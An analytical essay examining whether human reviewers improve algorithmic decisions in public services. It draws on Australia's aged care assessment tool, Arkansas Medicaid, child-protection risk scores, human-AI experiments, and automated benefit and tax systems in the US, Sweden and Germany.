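Anderson called the IAT a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had argued the opposite in an internal email, writing that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black-box model. The official also acknowledged that the Rules left out the regression equations. The software was apparently simple enough to explain, but the department had not published enough for outsiders to follow it. The department released more information on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was not yet clear whether experts could use this to reproduce a person's result.

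UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in the Guardian, adds that the department had not made the assessment organisations meet the quality checks in their contracts or verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. These findings complicate the case for letting assessors override the algorithm. An experienced nurse who disagrees with the software is probably worth listening to, but an assessor without proper training may make the result worse. Poor checks on assessors also make the algorithm less reliable, because it depends on what they enter.

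Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often they were wrong. Some coverage obscures this. Orange City Life, for example, writes that many outcomes were inappropriate, but the evidence for that is individual complaints, such as one from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and was given a wait of ten to eleven months. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, which describes this case, rightly warns that it is not a statistical evaluation. Neither are the more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has collected. Providers are paid from people's funding, so they also have an interest in higher funding levels.

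The most important of the report's ten recommendations is to change the law so that the officials who approve assessments can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and referred to a narrower process for complex cases. Anderson also asks for a full review of the assessment legislation and of the rules behind the algorithm, an independent clinical evaluation, stronger audits, and clearer explanations of how to seek a review.

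### The case for a uniform result

The department's defence is that people with similar needs should get the same funding, whoever assesses them. This is a serious argument, because the assessors work for many organisations, under contracts worth A$1.5 billion over five years, and some would no doubt use an override more generously than others. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, has also said the previous system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. If he is right, human discretion had not been working well either.

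When a budget is fixed, money for one person's higher level must come from someone else, possibly someone still waiting. This applies less clearly to 2025–26, when money may have been left over. Rebekha Sharkie, a crossbench member, told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and Rae blamed providers that could not expand fast enough. Even with money left over, a higher level for one person might still have used up scarce carers.

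The algorithm guarantees equal treatment only for people whose forms are the same. Two assessors can record the same person differently, particularly when they must judge how well a relative is coping as a carer. An assessor who cannot change the result may also be tempted to change the answers that lead to it. She might describe Margaret's daughter as unavailable because the software would otherwise give Margaret too low a level of care. An override with a written reason leaves a record that an auditor can examine, but an adjusted answer looks like any other. A ban on overrides can therefore move discretion into the answers on the form, where the department is less able to see it.

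The department could allow exceptions and still keep most of the consistency. It might require a second clinician to approve any change of more than one level, and compare how often each organisation departs from the software. An organisation with an unusually high rate would have to explain it. These checks would take time, which was scarce in October 2025, when about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment. However, only disputed results would need a second opinion.

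### The routes added in 2026

The government has added ways to question a result, but assessors still cannot make the final decision. In June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which causes rapid paralysis, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. The pathway helps people whose diagnosis it covers, but someone with a rarer illness that progresses just as fast would need a separate rule.

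In July the government announced a process by which assessors can refer results that look wrong to the department. Assessors can change what goes into the tool, but the algorithm still sets the funding. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called this "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates to take part and the rules to reflect changes in a person's situation. Anderson doubted that the process was enough. On 16 October the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

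Parliament has been more willing to restore the override. On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill sponsored by the Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and entitle anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to a reassessment if they believe the result was wrong.

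According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, assessors could overturn a result that understated a person's needs or priority. If they could not also lower a result that was too high, overrides would only raise spending, and the minister's objection about fairness would be stronger. A power to change results in either direction would be easier to defend, though few assessors would like using it to cut someone's care.

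The bill also needs the approval of the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. In late November a Senate committee was still asking for the law to change. Its interim report on Support at Home recommends that clinicians be able to override the algorithms (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). A Greens senator chairs the committee, so its view is not independent of the bill's sponsors. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) carries more weight because it is more independent, and it also lists flaws in the tool among the reasons older people's health is declining faster than it should.

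Ministers have softened their position. In March Rae said the tool was "doing a good job". In October he and the health minister acknowledged that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right". They have promised an independent review, due in the first half of 2027, of how the software sets funding and priority. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported that an earlier "rapid review" of the priority rules did not cover human oversight.

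### Arkansas and its nurses

Arkansas made a similar change ten years before Australia, and lawsuits there exposed software errors that individual complaints might never have revealed. Arkansas Medicaid pays for attendants who help disabled and older people wash, dress and eat at home. Before 2016, a nurse interviewed each person and used her judgment to set the weekly hours. In January 2016 the state kept the interview but had an algorithm set the hours. The algorithm used about 60 items from the assessment to sort people into groups, each with its own allowance of hours, and the nurse could not change the result.

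Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. The algorithm cut this to 32, although she was no more able to look after herself than before. Colin Lecher reported her case in The Verge in 2018. Other people gained hours, as one would expect when a single formula replaces the habits of many nurses. The state argued that the old method had been subjective and that the new one treated people alike, which is essentially the argument the Australian department made.

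Lecher's article also describes errors in the software. The company that installed it used a version that did not account for diabetes-related problems, and also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly reducing their hours. The answers also contained absurd errors, such as one assessor recording that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

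A nurse with the power to override the algorithm could have corrected each of these cases, if she noticed the mistake and was willing to disagree with the computer. But she could not have fixed the code, so a nurse would have had to spot the same mistake for every client with cerebral palsy until someone collected the overrides and asked why so many involved that diagnosis. Overrides are therefore most useful to an agency that studies how its staff use them.

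The courts stopped the algorithm without deciding how much care anyone needed. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge found that the state's notices did not adequately explain why people were losing hours. In a separate case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued. In May 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. He then rejected an attempt to bring the algorithm back by emergency rule. Arkansas moved to another method in 2019.

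These rulings required explanation and public notice, but neither required an override, so a state could comply with both and still leave its nurses unable to correct a result. Neither the courts nor the nurses could decide how generous the programme should be. This type of algorithm ranks people by the care that similar people tend to use, and officials then choose how many hours each group receives. If they choose too few, Dobbs will not have enough help even if the software makes no errors.

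Publishing the formula would not necessarily have exposed the coding errors in Arkansas either, because the installed software differed from the design. Someone had to compare the software's results with what the formula should have produced. Australia's review could make the same comparison by running a sample of completed assessments through an independent copy of the algorithm. It would also need experienced clinicians to assess some of the same people without seeing the software's result, since an accurate copy would reproduce any mistake in the formula.

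## Experiments on what human reviewers add

Letting Australian assessors override the aged care algorithm would help older people only if the assessors mostly changed wrong results and left correct ones alone. Reviewers in any service will sometimes change correct results or leave wrong ones in place, and simple arithmetic shows when their corrections outnumber their mistakes.

### When review lowers the error rate

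Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refuse Ana's disability allowance. The software gets a share *e* of cases wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of those wrong results, but they also spoil a share *f* of the right ones by changing them. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The table applies this to 10,000 invented cases, with reviewers who correct 40% of wrong results and spoil 1% of right ones.

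| | Software errs in 5% of cases | Software errs in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results before review | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong results that reviewers correct | 200 | 40 |
| Right results that reviewers spoil | 95 | 99 |
| Wrong results after review | 395 | 159 |
| Error rate after review | 3.95% | 1.59% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns, but they do more harm than good in the second because there are few errors to correct and slightly more correct results to spoil. With these values of *d* and *f*, review lowers the error rate only if the software errs in more than about 2.4% of cases. An agency that counts only overrides won't notice this. It would see 295 in the first service and 139 in the second, but not that 68% of the first were improvements, compared with 29% of the second.

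The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. Suppose all 10,000 cases are refusals. In the second service, reviewers pay 40 people who were entitled and 99 who were not. The error rate goes up, but the review still does more good than harm if a wrongful denial is at least two and a half times as bad as a wrong payment. A wrongful denial is probably that bad for someone who would miss the rent. This is a reason to review refusals before approvals. New Zealand's benefit system does nearly the reverse, since it suspends benefits automatically.

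Review also takes time. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 refusals takes 2,500 hours, or 12.5 hours for each wrongful denial that reviewers correct in the first service and 62.5 hours in the second. A helpline might prevent more wrongful denials with the same hours. Review also delays decisions, which matters more for some than for others. A person keeps their benefit while an official checks a decision to stop it, but checking every approval makes every entitled applicant wait.

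### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily, lowers the share of wrong results that reviewers correct. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as pilots in highly automated cockpits sometimes do. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Some of the Michigan investigators who confirmed false fraud findings may have made errors of commission.

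Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. After seeing a machine make a mistake, they ignore its advice even when it is more accurate than they are, so they change a larger share of its correct results to wrong ones. Warning staff not to trust the software may therefore only replace one kind of mistake with another.

According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, time pressure and complicated tasks worsen automation bias, and having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. Benefits offices often have complicated cases and a backlog, so automation bias is likely there.

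### Laboratory experiments

The computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran some of the best-known experiments on this question. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked people recruited online to read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a statistical risk score, which made their estimates more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying it. They judged the score's accuracy poorly, and the score raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

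Green used this to criticise government policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). According to the summary in Yorke's *Beyond accuracy* (2026), policies that require human oversight often rest on assumptions about reviewers' abilities that still need evidence. Green also argued that requiring oversight can do harm, because an agency may use it to justify a faulty system and then blame the official who failed to catch the fault. He wanted agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt the software. That is reasonable, but an agency that wants to remove its reviewers should equally have to show that the software works without them.

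The 2019 experiments tested simple risk scores on people without professional training. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a broader meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. Because the experiments used different scales, the analysis expresses each difference in performance in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' *g*. Values around 0.2 count as small and those around 0.5 as medium.

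Most of those systems predate the current language models, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they pool 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |
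| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

People with AI therefore did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The newer result is less certain than one would expect from the number of papers. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Fewer than a tenth of the 1,955 results also included a measurement of the AI alone.

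An agency thinking of removing its reviewers needs to know how people with AI compare with AI alone. The average in the 2024 analysis combines opposite results. When the AI was better than people, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46.

One research team in that analysis ran the same experiment on different tasks, using an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI at identifying birds. The error formula implies that people in the hotel task changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, even if they corrected none of its mistakes. It also implies that people in the bird task corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good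 at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

The value of a reviewer depends largely on whether officials or software are more accurate at the particular decision, which few agencies have measured. Agencies can't work this out from the average results of the experiments, because results varied greatly and most of the variation reflected real differences between the tasks, people and systems rather than chance.

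In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when they and the AI did different parts of a task, and when the AI explained its answer. Explanations had made no clear difference in the older studies. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the 2026 findings are correlations, and that the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Wrong scores at the Allegheny County hotline

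The best evidence from real public services comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model trained on past cases that uses county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Reports with the highest predicted risk that a child will be removed from home carry a "mandatory" label, and workers need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating them.

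For some time after the launch, a technical fault fed wrong data into the model. Some database searches returned zero for families that did have a history, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. No ethics committee would have allowed this as an experiment on real children, but the fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. They examined 11,802 reports up to December 2017.

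The workers often acted as if they knew the correct score. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated it about equally often whatever score appeared, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators who then visited the families mostly supported these choices. Where the score had been too low, the county opened a case for more than half of the families, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

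Workers handled scores that were too high less well. They investigated 66% of all reports that showed the mandatory label, and 57% of those that showed it by mistake. Some decisions not to investigate correctly labelled reports may have been right, since a family with a long history can be the subject of a trivial report. Still, a wrong label probably led workers to investigate some families they would otherwise have left alone.

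The fault was also one that staff could catch, because they could look up the correct history in the county's records. The study provides much less evidence about mistakes that a model makes with accurate data, when nothing in the file looks wrong. The score was also only slightly off in most of the affected reports.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny investigations

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had let the Allegheny tool decide alone. They reported that workers had cut the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated from 20 percentage points to 9. After the county supplied cleaner data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported in their *Extended Analysis* that workers had cut the gap from 17.9 points to 7.1. The table uses the corrected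 data, and its last row is calculated from their published counts.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone, investigating every score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| The tool alone, investigating only the mandatory label | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

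Workers produced almost the same gap with the tool as without it. They reduced the gap only in comparison with a policy that the county has never used and probably could not afford, since it would mean investigating 58% of the children instead of fewer than half. But the finding doesn't depend on that large number of investigations, because a policy of investigating only the mandatory reports would cover about a quarter of the children and still have a wider gap than the workers did.

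The researchers also watched and interviewed the workers, and found that they considered the whole report and adjusted for what the score left out. According to a blog post of the same title from the research lab GroupLens (2022), one worker looked at criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, because a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A model that counts old convictions will give higher scores to groups that the police arrested more often, so workers who ignore those convictions could narrow the gap.

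A narrower gap is an improvement only if the extra investigations of Black families were unnecessary, and the data do not settle whether they were. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers, at 51.0% against 46.5%, but in the corrected data the workers were more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The measure is also questionable because it counts a decision as right if it matches later events that the tool predicts, such as a child's removal from home, and an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

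### A randomised trial in child protection

The Allegheny studies examined decisions the county had already made. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports each morning. The trial randomised, by household, whether the team could see the tool's score, and tracked 4,681 children using hospital records that the tool's designers did not have.

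Children whose team could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small effect that is only just statistically significant. The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, so the benefit came from choosing different families, though not simply from investigating more of those with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to search for a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

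The trial measures the effect of giving a team of professionals a score. It can't directly measure what the team adds to the score, because the law and practical constraints ruled out letting the tool decide alone for a group of children. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool alone would have done worse, both in protecting children and in treating groups equally. This is plausible, but the tool was a weak comparison because its score ignored what the caller had just reported. A child with no history could receive a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required the county to investigate anyway. The team might have less of an advantage over a system that used the text of the report. The study also belongs to a research programme led partly by one of the tool's developers, although the hospital outcomes are independent of her team.

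### Why the laboratory and the field may disagree

Laboratory and field studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Laboratory experiments usually compare overall accuracy, and on that measure the corrected Allegheny data show workers and the tool almost level. The more favourable field findings are about outcomes such as catching particular faults or treating groups more equally, and a reviewer can improve both without raising the system's overall accuracy.

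The main remaining difference is probably the information reviewers had. Green and Chen's participants saw a short profile and a score that summarised much the same facts, so they had little to add. A hotline worker hears details that no county database contains, such as a caller's description of a bruise or a neighbour's grudge. Hotline workers were also trained and experienced, and they knew that a mistake could leave a child in danger. The 2026 meta-analysis likewise found that online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants.

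The tasks also differ in their aims. In an experiment, everyone predicts one outcome, such as whether a child will end up in foster care, and is scored on that prediction. Hotline workers have to decide whether a visit would help, so software that is better at the prediction may still make worse decisions.

Not every field study favours the professionals. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the racial gap in detention grew. The favourable cases show that review can work in a public service but not how often it does, partly because agencies that open their data to researchers, as Allegheny County did, may run their services better than those that refuse.

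### Language models at Colorado's labor department

Checking text from a language model is a different job from checking a number, which is what the systems in Allegheny County and in the child protection trial produced. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with officials who decide unemployment claims at the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment.

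When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official called an adjudicator sends them questions. Writing good questions takes time and experience. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, built a tool that suggests topics and drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. In the trial, adjudicators wrote questions for old claims but did not decide the claims.

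Eight adjudicators took part. Each was to work on ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, with the starting condition chosen at random. The 200 claims all came from people who had quit their jobs. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and the eight adjudicators produced 788 drafts in total. Six reviewers from the department, mostly quality staff, then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

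| Drafts compared | Comparisons | What the quality reviewers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool, adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear preference |
| Adjudicator with the tool, tool alone | 202 | Strong preference for the adjudicator with the tool |
| Tool alone, questions sent when the claim was new | 90 | Tool 54%, original 31%, equal 14% |
| Adjudicator alone in the trial, questions sent when the claim was new | 105 | Trial 56%, original 26% |

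The second row bears on removing human review. Adjudicators improved the drafts, so an agency that sent them out unedited would have asked claimants worse questions. But the editing took up the time that the tool might have saved. Adjudicators with the tool were only 4 seconds faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they asked 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. In this trial, the department would therefore have gained neither speed nor quality by giving these adjudicators the tool, although all eight called it useful.

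Magesh and colleagues found no sign that adjudicators trusted the tool too much or too little. Adjudicators used its draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it only 1% of the time. But the researchers did not plant serious mistakes in the drafts, so the trial can't show whether an adjudicator would notice a fluent question based on something the claimant never said.

The paper also states that the tool alone "significantly outperformed" the original questions, but with 90 comparisons this result falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.1). The last comparison in the table shows that adjudicators without any AI also did much better in the trial than their colleagues had done originally. They may have been more skilled than average, since managers helped choose them, or they may have taken more care because they were being studied. They may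 also have benefited from having no backlog and all the relevant facts on one screen, which an agency could provide without buying a language model.

The tool may be more helpful to weaker adjudicators. Two of the eight said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the quality reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with it. If this holds for larger groups, claimants' treatment would depend less on which adjudicator got their file, but two people are too few to establish it. The tool used a small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-3, because the claims data could not leave the state's own systems. A current model's output might need less editing.

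### Time, independent information and authority

Colorado's trial and the Allegheny studies suggest what reviewers need, although neither varied these conditions one at a time.

Reviewers need time to do more than agree. Allegheny workers had time to look up a family's records, and Colorado's adjudicators edited without a queue of claimants. An office that gives its staff two minutes per file may still report that a person reviewed every decision, but most of its reviewers will only have had time to read the result.

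Reviewers also need information that the software did not use, or at least a way to check what it did use. Allegheny County workers had both, from the caller's story and the original records. The tax officials who suspended child benefit in 2025 handled every case personally, but without the pay records that would have cleared thousands of families. It also matters whether reviewers form a view before they see the score. Allegheny workers gathered the facts and made a recommendation before they ran the tool, much as the Maxim Institute proposes for New Zealand. An official who has already formed a view can compare it with the score, whereas one who sees the score first may look only for reasons to accept it. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the Allegheny workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and ask whether later recruits would do as well, since reviewers can lose the skill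 or never acquire it.

Authority is the easiest condition to write into a rule. Allegheny workers could reject a score, and needed a supervisor's approval only to override the mandatory label. They still left a third of the reports with that label uninvestigated. Australia's aged care assessors have plenty of information but lack the authority to override. Formal authority may not be enough if managers treat every override as a mistake. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring that the people who oversee high-risk systems have competence, training, authority and support, according to Yorke.

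Working in teams may also help. The Colorado child protection teams had to agree on every decision, and the tool improved equality between groups of children more when the team was larger. A benefits agency couldn't afford five people per claim, but it could ask a second official to review disputed claims.

### Which cases reach the reviewer

No agency that makes hundreds of thousands of decisions can review all of them carefully. A common plan is to let the software decide high-confidence cases and send the rest to officials. The officials' skill then affects only the cases they receive.

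Yorke's experiment shows that this plan can depend heavily on how the model is run. The experiment used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke ran the model in eight reasonable ways, such as with and without worked examples in the instructions. Measured against human coders' labels, accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a hypothetical rule that sent answers to a reviewer when the model's confidence score was below 0.99 would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of them, depending on the version.

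The share of mistakes that would reach a reviewer can be worked out from the published percentages for two of the versions.

| | Standard instructions | Model reasons step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all answers | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Answers sent to a reviewer | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of answers not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of all mistakes sent to a reviewer (calculated) | about 65% | about 2% |

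Reviewers who correct 40% of the mistakes they see would correct about 26% of all mistakes in the first version and fewer than 1% in the second. An agency could switch from the first version to the second, see little change in accuracy on its test, and not realise that it had almost abolished human review.

Yorke did not test any reviewers, so the 40% comes only from the invented example. The extreme result for step-by-step reasoning may also come from how the confidence score was extracted, since it was sometimes read from a point before the model had reached its final answer. Agencies could make the same mistake. Topic labels are more often a matter of opinion than benefit decisions are, so some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable readings.

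Sending a case to an official only when different versions of the model disagree would not solve the problem. Reviewers would not have seen 191 questions, about 16% of the total, to which all eight versions gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one.

An agency can measure what its rule misses by sending reviewers a random sample of the cases the software was confident about, mixed in with the others so that the reviewers can't tell them apart. If the reviewers find 30 mistakes in 500 such cases, about 6% of the decisions that no official normally sees are wrong. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the reviewers will have missed some mistakes.

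## Automated services that work without case-by-case review

Massachusetts once used software to enrol people in free health insurance if they didn't choose a plan themselves. When the state stopped, new enrolment in that group fell by a third. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that services get worse when no official handles each case. There are similar results for tax credits and health coverage renewals. Sweden and Germany also let software make some tax decisions on its own.

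### Automatic enrolment in health insurance

Commonwealth Care, which ran from 2006 to 2013, offered subsidised health insurance to Massachusetts adults on low incomes who had no other cover. An applicant filled in a six-page form, and the state decided whether she was eligible. If she was, it wrote to ask which insurer's plan she wanted. Every plan was free for people below the federal poverty line, and if a new applicant in this group didn't answer within 14 days, software chose a plan and enrolled her. About a third of the group's new members joined that way.

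The state suspended automatic enrolment in mid-2009 to save money. The plans stayed free, and people could still choose one by phone, by post or online, but those who did nothing now got no insurance. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, Shepard and Wagner (2025) compared people below the poverty line, who were affected by the change, with people just above it, for whom the state had generally not used automatic enrolment. New enrolment below the line fell by 32.6% relative to the comparison group. The number of people actively choosing a plan did not rise, so hardly anyone had been leaving the choice to the state on purpose. Enrolment jumped when the state brought the policy back for three months in 2010, then fell again, so the link between the policy and enrolment is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

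The effect was about as large as that of raising premiums by $470 a year. In other studies of similar people, reminders and simpler information raised take-up by only 1 to 4 percentage points. The people who enrolled passively were healthier than the others, with 44% lower medical spending, but also poorer. Few seem to have been enrolled by mistake, since under 4% of members also had other insurance.

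However, the state, not the software, had decided who was eligible, and a social worker or hospital employee had often helped with the form. The change in 2009 added a task for the applicant, so the study shows the effect one extra step can have. It does not compare decisions made by software with decisions checked by an official.

The Massachusetts exchange also used software to keep people insured. If members stopped paying their premiums, it moved them to a free plan where one was available. McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner found in *Can Automatic Retention Improve Health Insurance Market Outcomes?* that this happened to 14% of consumers a year.

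### Electronic filing and tax credits

The Earned Income Tax Credit pays money to low-income American workers, but only if they file a tax return. During the 1990s, states began at different times to accept state income tax returns electronically, which made it more attractive to file federal returns that way. Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches (2007), in *Electronic filing, tax preparers and participation in the Earned Income Tax Credit*, used these differences in timing to compare states between 1988 and 1999. They mainly examined returns with incomes of about $10,000 to $30,000.

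After a state introduced electronic filing, the share of all its taxpayers who were in this income group and filed their federal return electronically rose by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. New claimants of the credit accounted for an estimated 79% of that increase. The result is less secure than the one from Massachusetts because it is clear only for incomes between $10,000 and $20,000, and it is not statistically significant when the comparison includes only states with four years of data before and after the change.

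Very few of these people filed from home. Even in 1999, only about 8% of electronic returns were filed online, and professional tax preparers filed most of the rest. Preparers could earn more from electronic returns because they also sold loans against the expected refund. Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches suggest that this gave them a reason to look for customers who would otherwise not have filed. If so, the technology raised take-up by giving preparers a financial reason to help claimants, which supports the case for human support. This explanation fits a later field experiment, *Tax Filing and Take-Up*, in which letters from the tax agency about free help with tax returns modestly increased filing, and many of the new filers claimed the credit.

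The private helpers were expensive because their fees and loans used up part of the credit. Some of the new claims counted in the study may also have been wrong.

### Medicaid renewals from existing data

States must regularly check whether people on Medicaid still qualify. They first try an *ex parte* renewal, which uses data the government already has. According to the National Association of Medicaid Directors, state wage records are among the most commonly used sources, and some states also use food assistance data, prison records and death records. If the data confirm that a person qualifies, the state renews her coverage without asking her for anything. If they don't, it sends her a form. Federal rules do not let a state end coverage based on these data without first asking the person for more information.

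The *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees the programme, gives the outcomes for the 5.7 million people due for renewal in May 2026. The last column is calculated from the snapshot's rounded percentages.

| Outcome | Share of everyone due | Share of those not renewed from existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed from existing data | 48% | – |
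| Renewed after returning a form | 20% | 38% |
| Lost coverage for procedural reasons | 15% | 28% |
| Lost coverage because the form showed they did not qualify | 5% | 9% |
| Still pending at the end of the month | 13% | 25% |

About 2.7 million people therefore kept their coverage in one month without doing anything. Among the others, three times as many lost it over paperwork as lost it because their form showed they did not qualify. Like other counts of procedural denials, the 28% does not show how many people were wrongly denied.

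The share renewed from existing data ranged from 7% to 82% across states, which suggests that many states could renew far more this way. TechTarget reports that a federal team raised automatic renewals in California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin by showing officials which data and digital tools to use.

Automatic renewals declined in California and New Hampshire after temporary federal waivers that had made them easier expired in June 2025. The two states did not continue most of the waivers. Georgetown CCF's *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026), from a research centre on health coverage, compares the quarters before and after the change.

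| | California, before | California, after | New Hampshire, before | New Hampshire, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed from existing data | 78.0% | 35.7% | 74.4% | 26.8% |
| Renewed by any route | 90.8% | 69.2% | 86.6% | 64.2% |

In both states, the overall renewal rate fell by about half as much as the automatic rate. So roughly half of the people who would earlier have kept their coverage automatically kept it with a form, and the rest lost it or were still waiting. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, but no other state's automatic rate fell by more than 10 points in that quarter, so a national cause is unlikely. The waivers may also have let some ineligible people keep their coverage, but the figures do not show how many.

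Indiana's welfare system automated the handling of documents, but people still had to submit them, whereas an *ex parte* renewal makes most of them unnecessary. Wu and Meyer also contrast their results with earlier findings on automatic enrolment and electronic filing.

### Sweden's audit of automated decisions

In Massachusetts and in Medicaid, the software mostly granted or continued benefits. Sweden uses automation for a wider range of decisions. In 2020 the Swedish National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, individuals' annual income tax, and the permits people need before getting a driving licence. It concluded that automation had made the agencies more efficient and had probably made their decisions more uniform. But it criticised the agencies' control and follow-up, including how little they did to check whether the automated decisions were correct.

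This criticism limits what the favourable findings can prove. The audit is good evidence that automation saved time, but weaker evidence that people got the correct result, because software applies a mistaken rule as uniformly as a correct one.

In 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* examined a machine-learning model that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit officials should investigate. The benefit is paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child. The journalists found that the model wrongly selected women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. An agency can therefore approve most claims quickly and still treat some groups worse by wrongly investigating them more often.

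### Sampled review in German tax offices

Since 2017, German tax offices have been allowed to issue an income tax assessment without an official seeing the return. Employers, pension funds and health insurers send their own figures to the tax office, and a risk system flags returns that need an official's attention. The software issues the assessments for the rest.

The law replaces universal review with several partial checks. Officials must fully examine a large enough random sample of returns, as well as examine those that the risk system flags. They can also choose other returns to examine. The tax administration must regularly review whether the risk system works. Taxpayers can take a return out of full automation by using a free-text field to enter anything they think an official should consider. For example, a widow who doesn't know how to declare a foreign pension can explain this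 before the tax office makes its decision.

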